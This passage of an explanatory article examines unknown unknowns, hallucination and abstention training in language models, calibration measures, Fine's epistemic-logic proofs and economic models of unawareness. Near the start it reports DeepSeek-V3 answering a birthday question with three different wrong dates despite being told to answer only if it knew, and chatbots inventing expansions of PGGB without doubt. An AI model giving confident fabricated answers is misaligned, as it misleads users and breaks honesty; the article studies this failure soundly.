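# Unknown unknowns and the limits of teaching a model to say "I don't know"

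## Kinds of ignorance, and how a language model comes to have them

An unknown unknown is something that a person or system does not know and is unaware of not knowing. A known unknown is something they are aware of not knowing, such as a train time that a traveller has forgotten and knows to look up. The distinction is used in logic and statistics as well as computing. It has become a practical matter for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because developers try to train them to reply "I don't know" where they would otherwise invent an answer. Researchers disagree about whether that training can work when nothing in the model indicates that the knowledge is missing.

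Two questions show the contrast. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times in May 2025, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. The variation suggests that the model was guessing, because a model with a firm but mistaken date would probably have repeated it. A model asked what "entermolecule chemistry" means may explain the subject fluently, although Jung and Gonen (2026) made the term up from fragments of real words for *PhantomBench*.

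The tone of an answer is a poor guide to which case is which. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for and got three different wrong expansions, among them an investment fund and a "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None of the chatbots expressed any doubt. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines such output, usually called a hallucination, as a plausible but false statement that a language model generates.

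### Known and unknown unknowns

Donald Rumsfeld, then the US secretary of defense, made the phrase famous, though people in American defence procurement had used it since the 1960s. On 12 February 2002 a reporter asked him whether there was any evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, or was willing to. According to CNN's transcript, *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), Rumsfeld answered that there are known knowns, known unknowns and also unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know", and that the last tend to be the difficult ones. A reporter then asked whether the Iraqi link was itself an unknown unknown, and Rumsfeld declined to say. On the definition above, it could not have been one for anybody in the room, because the reporters had just raised the question and lacked only the answer.

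The exchange shows that something is an unknown unknown only relative to some system. Kalai knows his own birthday, and Jung and Gonen know that entermolecule chemistry does not exist. An observer can therefore identify a particular unknown unknown in a model without contradiction, even though the model could not do so itself at that moment. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) builds this relativity into its definitions by separating what a specific model does not know from what no human knows.

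The same survey allows for a less familiar case, in which a model has learned a fact but produces it only under some wordings of the question, so one failed answer does not prove that the model lacks the fact.

Each model has its own gaps, but the gaps overlap heavily because facts that few people wrote down are scarce in the text available to every developer. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested models from several families on a bank of rarely recorded facts, and every model lacked between 67% and 93% of them, depending on the language. For any two families, the facts missing from both made up 75% to 91% of the facts missing from at least one, which is more overlap than chance would produce for sets of that size.

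### Three senses of "outside its training"

People mean quite different things when they say a question is outside a model's training, and an argument that holds for one meaning may fail for another.

A model may lack a fact because its training text doesn't contain it. Nobody has published the birthdays of most private citizens, so training on more published text would not supply them. The training text does include thousands of other birthdays, so the model has the concept of a birthday and lacks only a particular person's date.

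The term "unknown unknowns" may refer to kinds of question missing from abstention training, the later stage in which developers teach a model when to decline. Suppose the developers use only questions about unrecorded dates as examples, and a user then asks in which year Einstein won his second Nobel Prize, though he won only one. The model's training text contains everything it needs to recognize the false premise, but none of the abstention examples involved one. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention, lists questions that are ambiguous or incomplete, questions that nobody could answer, questions that come with too little context or with conflicting information, and requests for the model's personal opinions. Abstention training can easily cover one of these kinds and omit the rest.

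(The statistical term for the general situation is an out-of-distribution input, meaning an input of a kind that the training data did not contain or almost never contained. Kalai and colleagues offer the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. No obscure fact is involved, yet the question may be rare enough in ordinary text to trip certain models.)

Or they may mean that the system has no concept of the possibility at all. Nobody can give a current example of a concept that no one has formed, since giving it would mean forming it, but there are past examples. A chemist in 1850 could wonder how much a lump of uranium ore weighed, but not whether it was radioactive, because the idea of radioactivity dates from the 1890s. This condition is unawareness, which differs from being unsure. The invented term is not an example of unawareness, because the term appears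 in the question and the model can correctly reply that there seems to be no such thing.

Apart from a missing concept, none of these senses of ignorance determines whether a person or model recognizes the gap. An unrecorded birthday, for example, can be a known unknown for one model and an unknown unknown for another. Someone who lacks a concept cannot have doubts about the particular possibility it describes, but may still suspect in a general way that there are possibilities they have no concept for.

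### How training produces the gaps

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model runs through an enormous collection of text while an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token which actually came next receives a higher probability. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

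p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it.

Nothing in this procedure tells the model which facts it is missing. A date nearly always follows the words "was born on", so a model that has learned the pattern will put most of its probability on dates, whether or not it has seen the person's name before. For Einstein, almost all of that probability should fall on 14 March, while for a stranger it should be spread across the calendar. That spread is the simplest way a model could represent ignorance, and it doesn't require training the model to abstain.

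Developers then train the model further, by example and by reward. In training by example, the model learns to reproduce good replies to sample questions. Wen and colleagues describe teaching abstention by collecting the model's own wrong or uncertain answers, replacing them with "I don't know", and training on the result. In training by reward, a scoring rule or a second model scores the model's answers, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The rule may, for instance, rank an abstention above a wrong answer. Either method can make the model decline questions it could have answered. Both also require a person or an automated system to identify which answers were wrong.

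Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, go through a further round of training that rewards correct answers to problems a program can check, mostly in mathematics.

### What it means for a model to have a confidence

Confidence here is a number, and *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods of obtaining it. Ten use token probabilities, thirteen use agreement among repeated answers, and four use the model's statements about itself.

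One can estimate a model's confidence in an answer directly from its token probabilities, either by multiplying them or by averaging their logarithms so that long answers are not penalized. But this estimate applies to only one wording of the answer. For example, "3 July" and "July 3rd" are the same answer, but the probability is split between them.

Measuring confidence by agreement avoids much of this. The researcher asks the model the same question K times and computes the share of answers that match the most common one. In the birthday case, K was three and no two answers matched, so the confidence was one third, the lowest possible value for three attempts.

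A stated percentage is simpler still, because the prompt asks for a number between 0 and 100. But the model has learned to produce that number in the same way as any other text.

What a model says and how much its answers disagree can give different indications of whether it knows something. DeepSeek-V3 was instructed to answer only if it knew, but it answered anyway. Its wording gave no sign of ignorance, though the disagreement among its answers did. Doubt can evidently be present in a model without appearing in its reply, and it matters a good deal whether training can make the reply express that doubt.

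Later training also changes which measures of a model's confidence are reliable. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, a model from 2023, which show that token probabilities on multiple-choice questions tracked accuracy well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that agreement in meaning among sampled answers also tracked accuracy remarkably well in pretrained models, but that instruction tuning by reinforcement learning and reasoning at length before the answer both disrupted this relationship. The confidence figures a model states partly make up for the loss. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), they can be more accurate than token probabilities in a model trained on human feedback, though they shift with the wording of the prompt.

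### Calibration and discrimination

"Tracked accuracy" can mean calibration or discrimination, and much of the dispute over self-knowledge in models depends on the distinction. A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its average accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days forecast to have a 70% chance of rain. Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates individual right answers from wrong ones.

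A model that answers ten questions, gets six right, and assigns 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, because 60% of its answers are right. But nobody could use those confidence scores to identify the four wrong answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make this point using a constant confidence of 0.6 in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*.

The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is easier to grasp than its name. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. If every answer carries 60%, all 24 pairs are ties, and the AUROC is 12/24, or 0.5, which is what coin-tossing would achieve. A perfect score is 1. Other ways of scoring the same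 ten answers give other results:

| Confidence attached to the ten answers | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 60% on all ten | Yes | 12/24 = 0.50 |
| 80% on five (four right), 40% on five (two right) | Yes | 17/24 ≈ 0.71 |
| 99% on the six right, 98% on the four wrong | No | 24/24 = 1.00 |

The middle row is the realistic one. If that model abstains whenever its confidence is below 50%, it withholds three errors and two right answers, but still gives one wrong answer with 80% confidence. The bottom row shows that a badly calibrated model's confidence can perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Anyone who knew to set the threshold between 98% and 99% could remove every error.

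Yona and colleagues reviewed published results and found AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) reports similar figures for three mid-sized open reasoning models. A single stated confidence percentage had an AUROC of 0.71 in mathematics, 0.74 in the sciences and 0.69 in the humanities. Averaging stated confidence with agreement over two samples raised these to 0.84, 0.80 and 0.75, so each measure evidently carries information the other lacks.

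Very obscure facts may be an easier case. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* reports scores of 0.89 to 0.95 for a simple classifier that separates known from unknown facts by reading the model's internal activity before it generates anything. It also reports that a single sampled answer flags unknown facts with 91% to 97% precision. This is less impressive than it looks, because 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown, and flagging every question would therefore already give 67% to 93% precision.

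These measures let an experiment test for the two kinds of ignorance. If a model lacks the answer and its confidence is low, the gap is a known unknown, even if the model bluffs. If it repeats a wrong answer with high confidence, it has made a confident error, and the gap is an unknown unknown as far as that measure of confidence can show. Yona and colleagues use "hallucination" only for wrong information given without appropriate qualification, which would also include the birthday bluff. They hold that a model can learn to report the doubt it has, but that only more knowledge will fix the errors it has no doubt about.

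Some logicians argue that nobody can know their own unknown unknowns, and theorists of unawareness add that lacking a concept is different from having low confidence. Statisticians answer that it is sometimes possible to estimate how much is missing without knowing what it is. Among AI researchers, some blame scoring that rewards guesses, some hold that abstention training only brings out uncertainty already present in the model, and some would look for the remaining gaps from outside the model.

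## The argument that nobody can know their own unknown unknowns

In the *Apology* (translated by Harold North Fowler in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1914), Socrates tells the jury at his trial that the oracle at Delphi had said nobody was wiser than he was. He tried to prove the oracle wrong by questioning a politician with a reputation for wisdom. The man thought he was wise but wasn't. Socrates concluded that he was slightly wiser than the politician, because "what I do not know I do not think I know either". The craftsmen he questioned later knew things he didn't, but each assumed that skill in his trade made him wise about other important matters too.

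The politician's ignorance was an unknown unknown to him, but not to Socrates. Plato's *Meno* raises the question of how anyone could find such a gap for themselves. Meno asks how Socrates will look for something when he does not know what it is, and how he will recognize it if he finds it. Socrates restates this as the dilemma that nobody can inquire into what they know, because they have no need to, or into what they do not know, because they do not know what to inquire about. A traveller who has forgotten when her train leaves can ignore the dilemma because she knows which question to ask, but it is more serious for someone who doesn't realize there is a question.

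Socrates answers that the soul learned everything in earlier lives and only has to remember it. According to a review of Gail Fine's book *The Possibility of Inquiry* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Fine finds a simpler answer in the dialogue, that an inquirer can start from true beliefs about the subject without having knowledge of it.

Socrates also gives a demonstration by asking a slave boy for the side of a square with twice the area of another. The boy confidently answers that the side must be twice as long, which would give four times the area. Under questioning, he admits that he does not know. Plato has Socrates point out that the boy is now better off, because he would never have tried to learn something he thought he already knew. But the boy found the gap in his knowledge because somebody who could see his mistake asked him the right questions.

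### Fine's definitions

In *Ignorance of ignorance* (2017), the logician Kit Fine asked whether a person could ever know that they were in the boy's original position. The answer depends on exact definitions. Kp means "the person knows that p", where p is any statement, ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance whether p | Ip = ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p | She knows neither that p nor that not-p |
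| Rumsfeld ignorance | Ip ∧ ¬KIp | She is ignorant whether p and does not know that she is |
| Second-order ignorance | IIp = ¬KIp ∧ ¬K¬Ip | She knows neither that she is ignorant whether p nor that she is not |

Suppose Maya is sure that her train leaves at nine, but the timetable changed last week and it now leaves at 8:40. She does not know that the train leaves at nine, because that is false, and she does not know that it doesn't, because she believes it does. She is therefore ignorant whether the train leaves at nine. She is also Rumsfeld ignorant, because she thinks she knows the time and so does not know that she is ignorant. Rumsfeld ignorance is an unknown unknown about a single yes-or-no question.

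Maya is also second-order ignorant. She does not know that she is ignorant, and she cannot know that she is not ignorant, because that is false. Both conditions hold in her case, but one can hold without the other, and much of the debate about Fine's argument depends on when that happens.

### The proof that nobody can know their own Rumsfeld ignorance

The central proof needs only two assumptions. Whatever someone knows is true, and whoever knows that two things are both the case knows each of them. Suppose, for the sake of contradiction, that Maya knows she is Rumsfeld ignorant:

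1. K(Ip ∧ ¬KIp), which is the supposition.
2. KIp, because she knows the first part of what she knows in line 1.
3. K¬KIp, because she knows the second part as well.
4. ¬KIp, because what she knows in line 3 is true.

Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other, so the supposition is false.

To know her own unknown unknown, Maya would have to know both that she is ignorant of whether the train leaves at nine and that she does not know she is ignorant. But if she knows the first part, the second is false, and nobody can know a falsehood. Once she realizes that she is ignorant, she has an ordinary known unknown and can look at the timetable.

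Frederic Fitch showed in 1963, before Fine's paper, that nobody can know a statement of the form "q, and I do not know that q". Fan (2025) observes in *Axiomatizing Rumsfeld Ignorance* that Rumsfeld ignorance has exactly this form, with one's own ignorance in place of q. Fan also found that Rumsfeld ignorance remains unknowable when its two parts use different standards of knowledge, for example when being ignorant means lacking a true belief and failing to realize it means lacking knowledge in a stricter sense.

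### What follows if people always know what they know

Fine's other results need a further principle, that whoever knows something knows that they know it:

Kq → KKq

Philosophers call this the KK principle, or positive introspection. Together with the two assumptions above and the idealization that people know every logical consequence of what they know, it gives a standard system of logic called S4. Fine's argument then has four steps.

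The first is that second-order ignorance implies ignorance. Suppose Maya has read the new timetable and knows that the train does not leave at nine. By the KK principle, she knows that she knows this, so she can infer that she is not ignorant of whether it leaves at nine. She is therefore not second-order ignorant. The same reasoning applies to anyone who knows that p is true, so only an ignorant person can be second-order ignorant.

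Someone who is second-order ignorant by definition does not know that they are ignorant, and the previous step showed that they are ignorant. Second-order ignorance therefore implies Rumsfeld ignorance. Maya, who has not read the timetable, is ignorant and does not know it.

Nobody can know that they are second-order ignorant, either. If Maya knew she was second-order ignorant, she could infer that she was Rumsfeld ignorant and so would know that too, which the earlier proof rules out.

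Finally, second-order ignorance implies third-order ignorance. Maya is third-order ignorant if she knows neither that she is second-order ignorant nor that she isn't. The previous step showed that she cannot know that she is, and she cannot know that she isn't, because that is false. Repeating the argument gives fourth-order ignorance, fifth-order ignorance and so on without end. Fine compares the situation to "a black hole from which there is no epistemic escape".

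For any question, then, a person either knows the answer, is ignorant and knows it, or is ignorant at every level. The traveller who has forgotten her train time is in the second condition, and Maya is in the third. The black hole need not be permanent, since Maya will escape it as soon as somebody shows her the new timetable.

Fine regards the mathematics as fairly trivial but the result as surprising, because it seems that if Maya could list everything she knows, she could see that "the train leaves at nine" was missing and conclude that she did not know it. This would work only if she knew that the list contained all her knowledge and nothing else. In practice, she would write "the train leaves at nine" on the list herself.

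### Williamson's case against the KK principle

The KK principle is plausible if knowledge is defined strictly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reconstructs an argument for it by Jaakko Hintikka, who founded much of the logic of knowledge. Suppose that knowing something requires evidence so good that no later discovery could give a person reason to stop believing it. Discovering that they don't know it would be such a reason, so their evidence must also rule out that possibility. Hintikka recognized that everyday knowledge may not meet this standard.

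Timothy Williamson's best-known argument against the principle concerns a person who is freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly, and is hot by noon, paying close attention to how she feels throughout. Williamson assumes that knowledge must be safe, meaning that one could not easily have been wrong. The person cannot feel any difference over a millisecond. So if she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she must still feel cold a millisecond later. Otherwise she could easily have been wrong at the first moment, and her belief would not have been knowledge.

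The next assumption is that whenever she feels cold, she knows it. She feels cold at dawn, so she knows it, so she still feels cold a millisecond later, and so she knows that too. Repeating this step until noon implies that she feels cold at noon, when she is actually hot. To avoid this contradiction, Williamson rejects the added assumption and concludes that at some moment she feels cold without being in a position to know it. People also gain and lose knowledge gradually, so a parallel argument leads to the conclusion that at some moment someone knows a fact without being in a position to know that they know it.

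Williamson makes the same point in *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry* with a distant clock that has one hand and no markings. An observer can see roughly where the hand is pointing, so she knows that it is within a certain range. But positions at the edge of that range look the same to her as positions just beyond it. If the hand were at the edge, she would not know that it was within the range, and for all she knows, it is at the edge.

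Salow's *Iterated Knowledge Isn't Better Knowledge* gives a numerical example of what this does to Fine's results. You count 350 people in a lecture room. The count is exactly right, but you know that you could easily be out by five, so you know that there are between 345 and 355 people. Had there been 351 people, your count of 350 would have been out by one, and you would have known only that the number was between 344 and 356. In general, if the count is out by x, you know the number only to within x + 5.

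Suppose you know that there are between 345 and 355 people, and call this proposition p. You cannot rule out that the number is 351, in which case you would not know that p, so you do not know that you know it. You are second-order ignorant whether p without being ignorant whether p, which is something like an unknown *known*.

You can even know that you are second-order ignorant. Your count leaves open every number from 345 to 355. Whichever of them is correct, you could not rule out 350, where you would know that p, and you also could not rule out some neighbouring number, where you would not. So you are second-order ignorant on every possibility you are considering, and on Salow's model that is enough for you to know it. Fine proved the general result that, without the KK principle, knowing about one's own ignorance is logically consistent at every order.

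| Result | Does it need the KK principle? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can know a particular case of their own Rumsfeld ignorance | No |
| Rumsfeld ignorance implies second-order ignorance | No |
| Second-order ignorance implies ignorance | Yes |
| Second-order ignorance implies Rumsfeld ignorance | Yes |
| Nobody can know a particular case of their own second-order ignorance | Yes |
| Second-order ignorance implies third-order ignorance | Yes |

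*Fitchean Ignorance and First-order Ignorance* (2023) points out that a person who has both second-order ignorance and ordinary ignorance always has Rumsfeld ignorance. Without the KK principle, however, second-order ignorance does not guarantee ordinary ignorance.

Philosophers still disagree about the principle. Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh deny that knowledge has to be safe. They describe someone drinking pure water next to a person who has just won the lottery, and who would have poisoned the water if she had lost. The drinker could easily have been wrong that the water was pure, yet seems to know it. *Mr. Magoo's mistake (2008)* argues that the key premise in Williamson's argument is ambiguous and, properly read, doesn't count against the KK principle. Salow also notes that rival models of the headcount preserve the principle, and thinks his own discussion gives it some support.

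Little of this matters for unknown unknowns. Maya is Rumsfeld ignorant, and the proof that she cannot know this doesn't use the KK principle. If Williamson is right, the endless series of higher orders disappears, along with the claim that nobody can know they are second-order ignorant.

### The axiom that would abolish unknown unknowns

Some logicians adopt a companion to the KK principle called negative introspection, which holds that anyone who does not know something knows that they do not know it:

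¬Kq → K¬Kq

Under this axiom there are no unknown unknowns. Suppose Maya does not know that the train leaves at nine. By the axiom, she knows that she does not know this. She also does not know that it leaves at some other time, and by the axiom she knows that too. She therefore knows that she is ignorant of whether the train leaves at nine, so she is not Rumsfeld ignorant. Aldini, Graziani and Tagliaferri (2023), in *A Hierarchical Characterization of Ignorance in Epistemic Logic*, prove that the axiom also rules out second-order ignorance. They add that logics for computer science often include the axiom, but that it is unrealistic to expect every agent to satisfy it.

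The argument applies to anybody who mistakes a false belief for knowledge. Suppose Maya believes she knows that the train leaves at nine, but it doesn't. She does not know that it leaves at nine, because nobody can know something false. If her beliefs are consistent, she does not also believe that she doesn't know. Since people believe whatever they know, she cannot know that she doesn't know. The axiom implies that she does, so it is false of her. One such mistake is enough to refute the axiom for a given person, and almost everyone has made one.

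Aldini and colleagues show that someone can hold a false belief without falling into this trap. They describe a "Socratic" agent, who knows that she believes something and that she does not know it. If Maya thought "I believe it's nine, but I haven't checked", she would still be wrong about the train, but her ignorance would be a known unknown. This condition is much weaker than negative introspection because it concerns only one belief, not everything the person fails to know. Socrates' own claim in the *Apology* was broader, if he meant it to cover everything.

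### Asserting ignorance without knowing it

Carrara, Chiffi and colleagues (2019) reply to Fine in *We don’t know we don’t know* that asserting such ignorance may be justifiable even if nobody can know about it. They use a logic with a separate sign for assertion. In this logic, an assertion is justified if a proof of the asserted statement exists, whether or not anybody has found it, while K still stands for what actual inquirers know. A proof that Maya is Rumsfeld ignorant could exist, and it would justify asserting that she is, although Maya cannot know that she is.

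The reply depends on separating the person who has the proof from the person who lacks the knowledge. The paper admits that the result would be puzzling if they were the same person, because Maya would have a proof of something and also a proof that she did not know it. In practice, the proof might belong to a station clerk who has the new timetable and has just heard Maya say she has plenty of time before nine. The clerk can assert that Maya is Rumsfeld ignorant, but the clerk can also *know* it. Fine never denied that, so the theorem stands and Maya is no better off.

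*We Don't Know We Don't Know* goes further and calls Fine's limit an artefact of the formal system he used. That is fair for the results that need the KK principle, but not for the proof about Rumsfeld ignorance, which relies on much less than S4. The paper's example from science is also doubtful. It cites the neuroscientist Stuart Firestein, who says that the methods researchers developed for vision do not work for smell, and that they have no idea what strategy the brain uses instead. Researchers who say this know what they are missing, so it is a known unknown. It was an unknown unknown earlier, when they still expected the methods for vision to work for smell.

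### What the theorem rules out

The proof shows that a person cannot know about a particular case of their own Rumsfeld ignorance while it lasts. If any part of that description changes, the knowledge becomes possible. The clerk can know about Maya's ignorance at half past eight. Maya can know about it herself at nine, on an empty platform, when she can truly say that she had no idea half an hour earlier that she was wrong. Even at half past eight she can have a suspicion, which falls short of knowledge but may be enough to make her check.

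The proof also does not prevent her from discovering the gap. Discovery ends her Rumsfeld ignorance and leaves her with a known unknown, as it did for the boy in the *Meno*. Abstention training is meant to produce the same change in language models. The chatbots that invented meanings for PGGB needed only to register that they did not know what it stood for. They did not have to recognize it as an unknown unknown while it remained one, which would have been impossible. Logic therefore does not settle whether training can make a model register such gaps, and only experiments can.

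People can also know that they have gaps without knowing where, though one of Fine's theorems, which Fan restates, limits this knowledge. If the KK principle holds, then for any finite list of questions, nobody can know that at least one is a case of their own second-order ignorance. But the theorem applies only to ideal reasoners, who know every consequence of what they know, and it doesn't rule out knowing that an infinite series contains such a question.

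All these proofs assume that the ignorant person could consider the statement p, as Maya could consider whether a train leaves at 8:40. A chemist in 1850 had no concept of radioactivity and so could not have considered a statement about it. Theorists of unawareness use different models for such cases.

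## The argument that being unaware differs from being uncertain

When the economist Oliver Hart was planning his house, it never occurred to him that city regulations might forbid the driveway where he wanted it, so he had made no judgment about how likely that was. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) uses his case to introduce unawareness, which matters to economists because people cannot write a contract clause about an event that none of them has thought of.

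Economists use "unaware" broadly enough to cover both Hart, who knew what a regulation was, and the chemist of 1850, who had no concept of radioactivity. In *Unawareness*, Schipper (2014) contrasts the condition with two kinds of uncertainty. An investor faces risk if she can list everything that might happen and give each item a probability, and ambiguity if she can make the list but has trouble assigning the probabilities. An unaware investor cannot list everything that might happen.

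### Why a probability of zero is not enough

It is tempting to say that an unaware person just gives the event a probability of zero. A referee once told Schipper that this had become folk wisdom among readers of the literature. Schipper (2012), in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, replied with an example about a woman buying a firm that may face a costly lawsuit. She can choose between three contracts, which are otherwise the same:

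| Contract | Who pays for a lawsuit | If there is no lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The buyer | Nothing further |
| 2 | The seller | Nothing further |
| 3 | The seller | The buyer pays the seller extra |

A buyer who gives the lawsuit a probability of zero doesn't care whether she signs contract 1 or contract 2. She objects to contract 3, because she is certain that she would have to make the extra payment. To be indifferent between contracts 2 and 3, she would also have to give zero probability to no lawsuit. But a buyer who missed the relevant clauses in a long document, and never thought about lawsuits, is indifferent between all three. No probability produces that behaviour, because the probabilities of "lawsuit" and "no lawsuit" must add up to 1. In Schipper's model, this buyer's probability for the lawsuit is undefined.

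Schipper also shows that an outside observer could reproduce an unaware person's choices using zero probabilities. The observer would have to assign some of these zeros to sets of states that do not correspond to any event the person could think about, so the zeros would not describe her beliefs.

### The standard model of knowledge

The usual model of what someone knows starts with a set of states, Ω. Each state is a complete description of one way the world might be, and an event is a set of states. For example, the event "there is an intruder" is the set of all states with an intruder in them. For each state, the model specifies which states the person cannot rule out if that state is the true one. She knows an event E at a state if E contains every state she cannot rule out there. K(E) is the set of states at which she knows E, and ¬E is the set of states not in E.

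Dekel and colleagues illustrate this with a variation on a Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog barks at human intruders and a cat howls at intruding dogs.

| True state | What Watson hears | States he cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| a: human intruder | The dog barks | a |
| b: dog intruder | The cat howls | b |
| c: no intruder | Nothing | a, b, c |

Holmes would infer from the silence that nobody had come. Watson misses its significance, so at c he still cannot rule out anything.

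At a, and only there, Watson knows that there is a human intruder, so K({a}) = {a}. At b he can rule out a, so he knows that he lacks this knowledge. At c he cannot rule out a, so he neither knows that there is a human intruder nor knows that he doesn't know. This looks like unawareness, and several economists had modelled unawareness this way.

The problem arises when we ask whether Watson is aware of his own unawareness. Suppose Watson counts as unaware of an event if he does not know it, does not know that he does not know it, and so on without end. He is then unaware of a human intruder only at state c, so "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" is the event {c}. Watson does not know {c} at any state. Because he knows whatever is true at every state, he knows that he does not know {c}. He is therefore aware of {c}, which means that he is aware of being unaware of a human intruder. Dekel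 and colleagues accept that people may know they are unaware of something, but find it unreasonable that Watson should be aware of exactly what it is.

### The theorem that nobody is unaware of anything

Their theorem shows that the problem is not limited to Watson. They let U(E) be the set of states at which a person is unaware of E. They only require U(E) to meet certain conditions, rather than defining it in terms of knowledge. In the table, ⊆ means "is contained in", ∩ means "and", and ∅ is the event that contains no states.

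| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E) | If she is unaware of E, she does not know E and does not know that she does not know it |
| KU introspection | K(U(E)) = ∅ | She never knows that she is unaware of E in particular |
| AU introspection | U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) | If she is unaware of E, she is unaware of being unaware of it |
| Necessitation | K(Ω) = Ω | She always knows the event that contains every state |

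The proof takes one line:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

Applied to the buyer and the lawsuit, it runs as follows.

1. Suppose she is unaware of the lawsuit. By AU introspection, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.
2. By plausibility, applied to her own unawareness, she does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of the lawsuit.
3. By KU introspection, she never knows that she is unaware of the lawsuit. "She does not know that she is unaware of the lawsuit" is therefore true at every state, which makes it the event Ω.
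4. Putting steps 2 and 3 together, she does not know Ω.
5. By necessitation, she always knows Ω. This is a contradiction, so she was not unaware of the lawsuit.

Since the argument works for any event, a person who meets all four conditions cannot be unaware of anything. Watson is unaware of an event only because he violates AU introspection.

Dekel and colleagues tried two replacements for necessitation, which may seem the obvious condition to drop because real people don't know every truth of logic. Under the first, a person who knows E also knows whatever E implies, and it follows that anyone unaware of a single event knows nothing. Under the second, a person who is aware of E knows trivial truths about it, such as "E implies E", and it follows that anyone unaware of one event is unaware of every event and knows nothing.

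Schipper (2014) points out in *Awareness* that replacing knowledge with degrees of belief does not avoid necessitation either, since a person whose probabilities over Ω add up to 1 is certain of Ω.

Dekel and colleagues trace the result to the standard model's use of states as both the economist's and the buyer's descriptions of how the world might be. If the buyer has never thought of a lawsuit, her descriptions should leave it out, but in the standard model every statement, including any about a lawsuit, is either true or false at every state.

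### A ladder of vocabularies

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) replaces the single set of states with several, arranged from richer to poorer vocabularies, and gives the buyer a poorer vocabulary than the economist has. Its example adds a possible innovation that would raise the firm's value. Of the two possibilities, the buyer has thought only of the innovation and the owner only of the lawsuit.

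| Vocabulary | States |
|---|---|
| Lawsuit and innovation | Both; lawsuit only; innovation only; neither |
| Lawsuit | Lawsuit; no lawsuit |
| Innovation | Innovation; no innovation |
| Empty | One blank state |

There are nine states in all, and erasing whatever a poorer vocabulary cannot express turns a richer state into a poorer one. The event "lawsuit" contains the three states that specify a lawsuit, and its negation contains the three that specify no lawsuit. The other three, "innovation", "no innovation" and the blank state, belong to neither event.

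Suppose that both the lawsuit and the innovation will happen. The buyer thinks in the innovation vocabulary and considers two states possible, "innovation" and "no innovation", so she does not know that there will be an innovation. The event that she does not know this consists of the six states that mention innovation, including both states she considers possible. She therefore knows that she does not know, and the innovation is a known unknown.

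She doesn't know that there will be a lawsuit either. But the event that she doesn't know this consists of the six states that mention a lawsuit, and neither of the states she considers possible is among them. So she doesn't know that she doesn't know, and the lawsuit is an unknown unknown.

In this model, the proof fails at step 3. "She does not know that she is unaware of the lawsuit" now holds at only six of the nine states, so it does not follow by necessitation that she knows it.

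The example also shows why economists care about the distinction. In Schipper's version, a share is worth $100, a lawsuit would take $20 off and an innovation would add $20. The buyer thinks the share is worth $100 or $120, and the owner thinks it is worth $100 or $80, so at a price of $100 each expects to gain or break even. Well-known theorems rule out such trades between rational people who differ only in their information, but Heifetz and colleagues show that they can happen when people differ in what they are aware of.

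The drawback is a change in the logic of events. "Either there will be a lawsuit or there won't" is no longer true at every state, because it cannot be expressed at three of the nine. Holliday (2024) adds in *A partial-state space model of unawareness* that "E, and either E or F" can differ from plain E in this model, because F may bring in new vocabulary.

Holliday has a more serious objection to the definition that Heifetz and colleagues use, under which a person is unaware of E if they neither know E nor know that they don't know it. Maya, who is sure that her train leaves at nine when it really leaves at 8:40, meets both conditions. On this definition she is unaware of the possibility that it leaves at nine, even though she is planning her morning around it. The definition therefore wrongly counts every confident error as a failure to think of something.

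### Where the conditions have to hold

Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, argue that the theorem does not support the title of the paper it comes from. The theorem assumes that the conditions hold at every state, but some states are in a model only to represent what a person cannot rule out. For example, an economist might study rational traders who doubt one another's rationality, and her model would need states in which traders are irrational, though she does not think any of the traders are.

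In step 2 of the proof, the buyer does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of the lawsuit. A model represents a person's not knowing something by including a state at which that thing is false. Here, that would be a state at which the buyer *does* know that she is unaware of the lawsuit, but no such state can exist, because KU introspection holds at every state.

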